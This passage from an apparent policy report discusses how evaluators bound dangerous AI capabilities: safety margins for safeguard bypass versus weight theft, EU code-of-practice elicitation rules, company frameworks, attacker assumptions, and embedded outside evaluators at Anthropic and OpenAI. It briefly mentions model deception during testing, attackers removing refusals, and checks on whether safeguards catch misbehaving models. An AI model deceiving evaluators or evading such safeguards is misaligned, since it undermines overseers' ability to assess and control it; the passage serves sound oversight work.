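| Evaluators' best score | 50% | 60% |
| Gains on three earlier models | 4, 7 and 10 points | 6, 11 and 15 points |
| Margin (largest past gain) | 10 points | 15 points |
| Bound for the next six months | 60% | 75% |
| Compared with the 65% threshold | Below | Above |

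The group is the same in both columns, but the conclusion changes because theft lets the group train the model. The developer can release the system with its current precautions if it considers only a bypass, but if it considers theft plausible, it has to improve its security first, and a better classifier would make no difference.

The first conclusion is less secure than it looks. If the 50% came from 200 exercises, the true rate could be 57%, and adding the 10-point margin would give 67%. With 800 exercises, the uncertainty falls to about 3.5 points and the cautious total to 63.5%, which is still below the threshold.

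The two bounds also need to cover different periods. Redwood Research points out that as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep rerunning its tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds. Six months is therefore a sensible period for the bypass bound, with an earlier test if the developer changes the model, the tools or the safeguards. A thief keeps the copy whatever later tests find, so the margin for theft has to cover every improvement that outsiders might make for as long as the model is worth stealing. Three gains measured after six months are a poor basis for setting that margin.

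### What the written rules require

The main public rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

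The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's appendix on elicitation. Developers that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what likely misusers could do and how the developers expect the model to be used. Examples include more computing during the test, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The required effort therefore rises as methods improve. For a restricted model, matching a misuser who can get past refusals would mean testing the model with its refusals removed.

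According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code also says that when developers set margins, they must account for earlier gaps or limitations in their evaluations and for the risk that their safeguards fail. A developer that discovers it underestimated its last model should therefore use a larger margin for the next one. Developers do the full assessment just before release and again before major updates to their report, with lighter tests in between.

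Companies also have their own frameworks, which they revise often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests at the highest capability settings, with the best available scaffolding and a model variant that hardly ever refuses. It mentioned fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI plans to release the weights. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning in every case, partly because someone might steal weights the developer never meant to release. OpenAI's framework treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability.

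As of October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assumed that both jailbreaks and theft were possible. It called for testing models without refusal training and making some allowance for the fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could manage. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Signal and Syntax reports that an April 2026 update gave the company's independent governance body a bigger role in external review. Anthropic's 2026 biology tests used a helpful-only model, but the hacking tests it reported for Opus 5 involved no further training.

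The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework put the safety margin into the threshold by setting an alert level low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Lowering the threshold by ten points has the same effect as adding ten points to the score, but it keeps judgement out of the measured score, which makes scores easier to compare.

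The rules differ most on how much computing to allow. Under METR's protocol, the budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. A task that takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour would need a budget of at least $4,000, which pays for far more than the few million tokens that many tests allow. The EU code lets the developer set the amount based on its judgement of likely misusers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results from five attempts in some of its weapons-related tests.

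### How strong an attacker to assume

If evaluators assume the attacker is a state agency that has stolen the weights and has years to work on them, almost any capable model will exceed any threshold. The bound would then be the same for a model with excellent safeguards and one with none, so it could not help a developer choose between them.

To avoid excessive caution, METR designed a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars, and set low thresholds for a first round of tests. A developer that crosses one would often pause and run better tests instead of immediately paying for expensive precautions. METR acknowledges that a company under commercial pressure could design the better tests to give the answer it wants.

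Other people think that companies' efforts have been too weak. In the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one commenter complains that weaker elicitation, which was supposed to be temporary, was still in use almost three years later. Another replies that nobody has built the most capable version of a model when it comes out, because customers go on to build better scaffolding. That is true, and it is a reason to add a margin to the measured result, but companies should still test the specialised versions they already have. The same discussion suggests that some companies leave these out.

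Past evaluations support the critics. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not set an upper bound, because a little work on the scaffolding raised scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. AISI's token-limited tests and Anthropic's own tests of computer use also understated what models could do, as described earlier. Weak elicitation nearly always makes scores too low, so evaluators can't expect the errors to cancel out over many tests.

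The two complaints are compatible, since one is about which attacker to assume and the other is about how much effort to put into simulating that attacker. An evaluator can choose a modest attacker, such as a criminal group with $200,000, and still spend $1 million on elicitation. Stating separate bounds for two or three named attackers would also keep the strongest one from setting the bound for all of them. For a state agency that has the weights, testing may give no useful bound, and the decision may depend on whether the developer can prevent the theft.

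### Comparison with a known model

Evaluators can avoid stating an absolute bound by showing that the new model is no more capable than one whose risks people already accept, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Errors shared by both measurements cancel, so if the evaluators' methods underestimate both models by 15 points, the measured difference is still correct.

The errors cancel only if the methods underestimate the new model and the reference model by the same amount. Suppose the new model scores 50% and the reference model 55%, but the methods underestimate the new model by 15 points and the reference model by five. The true figures are 65% and 60%, so the new model is more capable. This is a particular risk for restricted models, because a restriction that the evaluators failed to remove lowers only the restricted model's score.

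According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU code requires developers to have independent evaluators test a model unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That judgement depends partly on whether the two models have similar benchmark scores. A developer that tested both models with their restrictions on could show that the products behave alike, but not that the models would still be alike if someone stole them and removed the restrictions.

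Comparison also needs an acceptable reference model, and a model judged acceptable may not remain so. If someone finds a way to elicit much more capability from the reference model, every model that passed by comparison with it needs a new assessment. For small changes to a well-studied model, comparison is probably more reliable than an absolute bound. It offers little help with the first model to reach a new level of capability, for which developers need the estimate most.

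### What access outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can give a bound only for attackers with no more access than the evaluator had. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outsiders at least a helpful-only model without external safeguards, and ideally good fine-tuning and reinforcement learning access too. The helpful-only model is enough to estimate what bypassing the safeguards would expose, but estimating what someone could do with a stolen model also requires the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning access.

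Evaluators also need good scaffolding and enough time. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warns that better scaffolding could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. Solaiman adds that other people may need the model's weights to reproduce a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the common practice of showing outsiders only the final version of a model shortly before release, because a company may have used the model internally long before then.

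For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which of it METR could publish.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR accepts no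 payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR's first reports on Anthropic since then show the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders who had seen only the public report would have had much less basis for disagreeing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

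OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Each group gets the resources OpenAI thinks its project needs, which may include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. METR may run its own elicitation experiments, but only on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

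OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

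OpenAI's first projects focus on whether models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch them. This can help show how likely a restriction is to fail, but it doesn't give outsiders a bound on what a thief could do with the weights. To get that bound, they would need to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks with a budget like the thief's, and no common standard yet entitles them to do so. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
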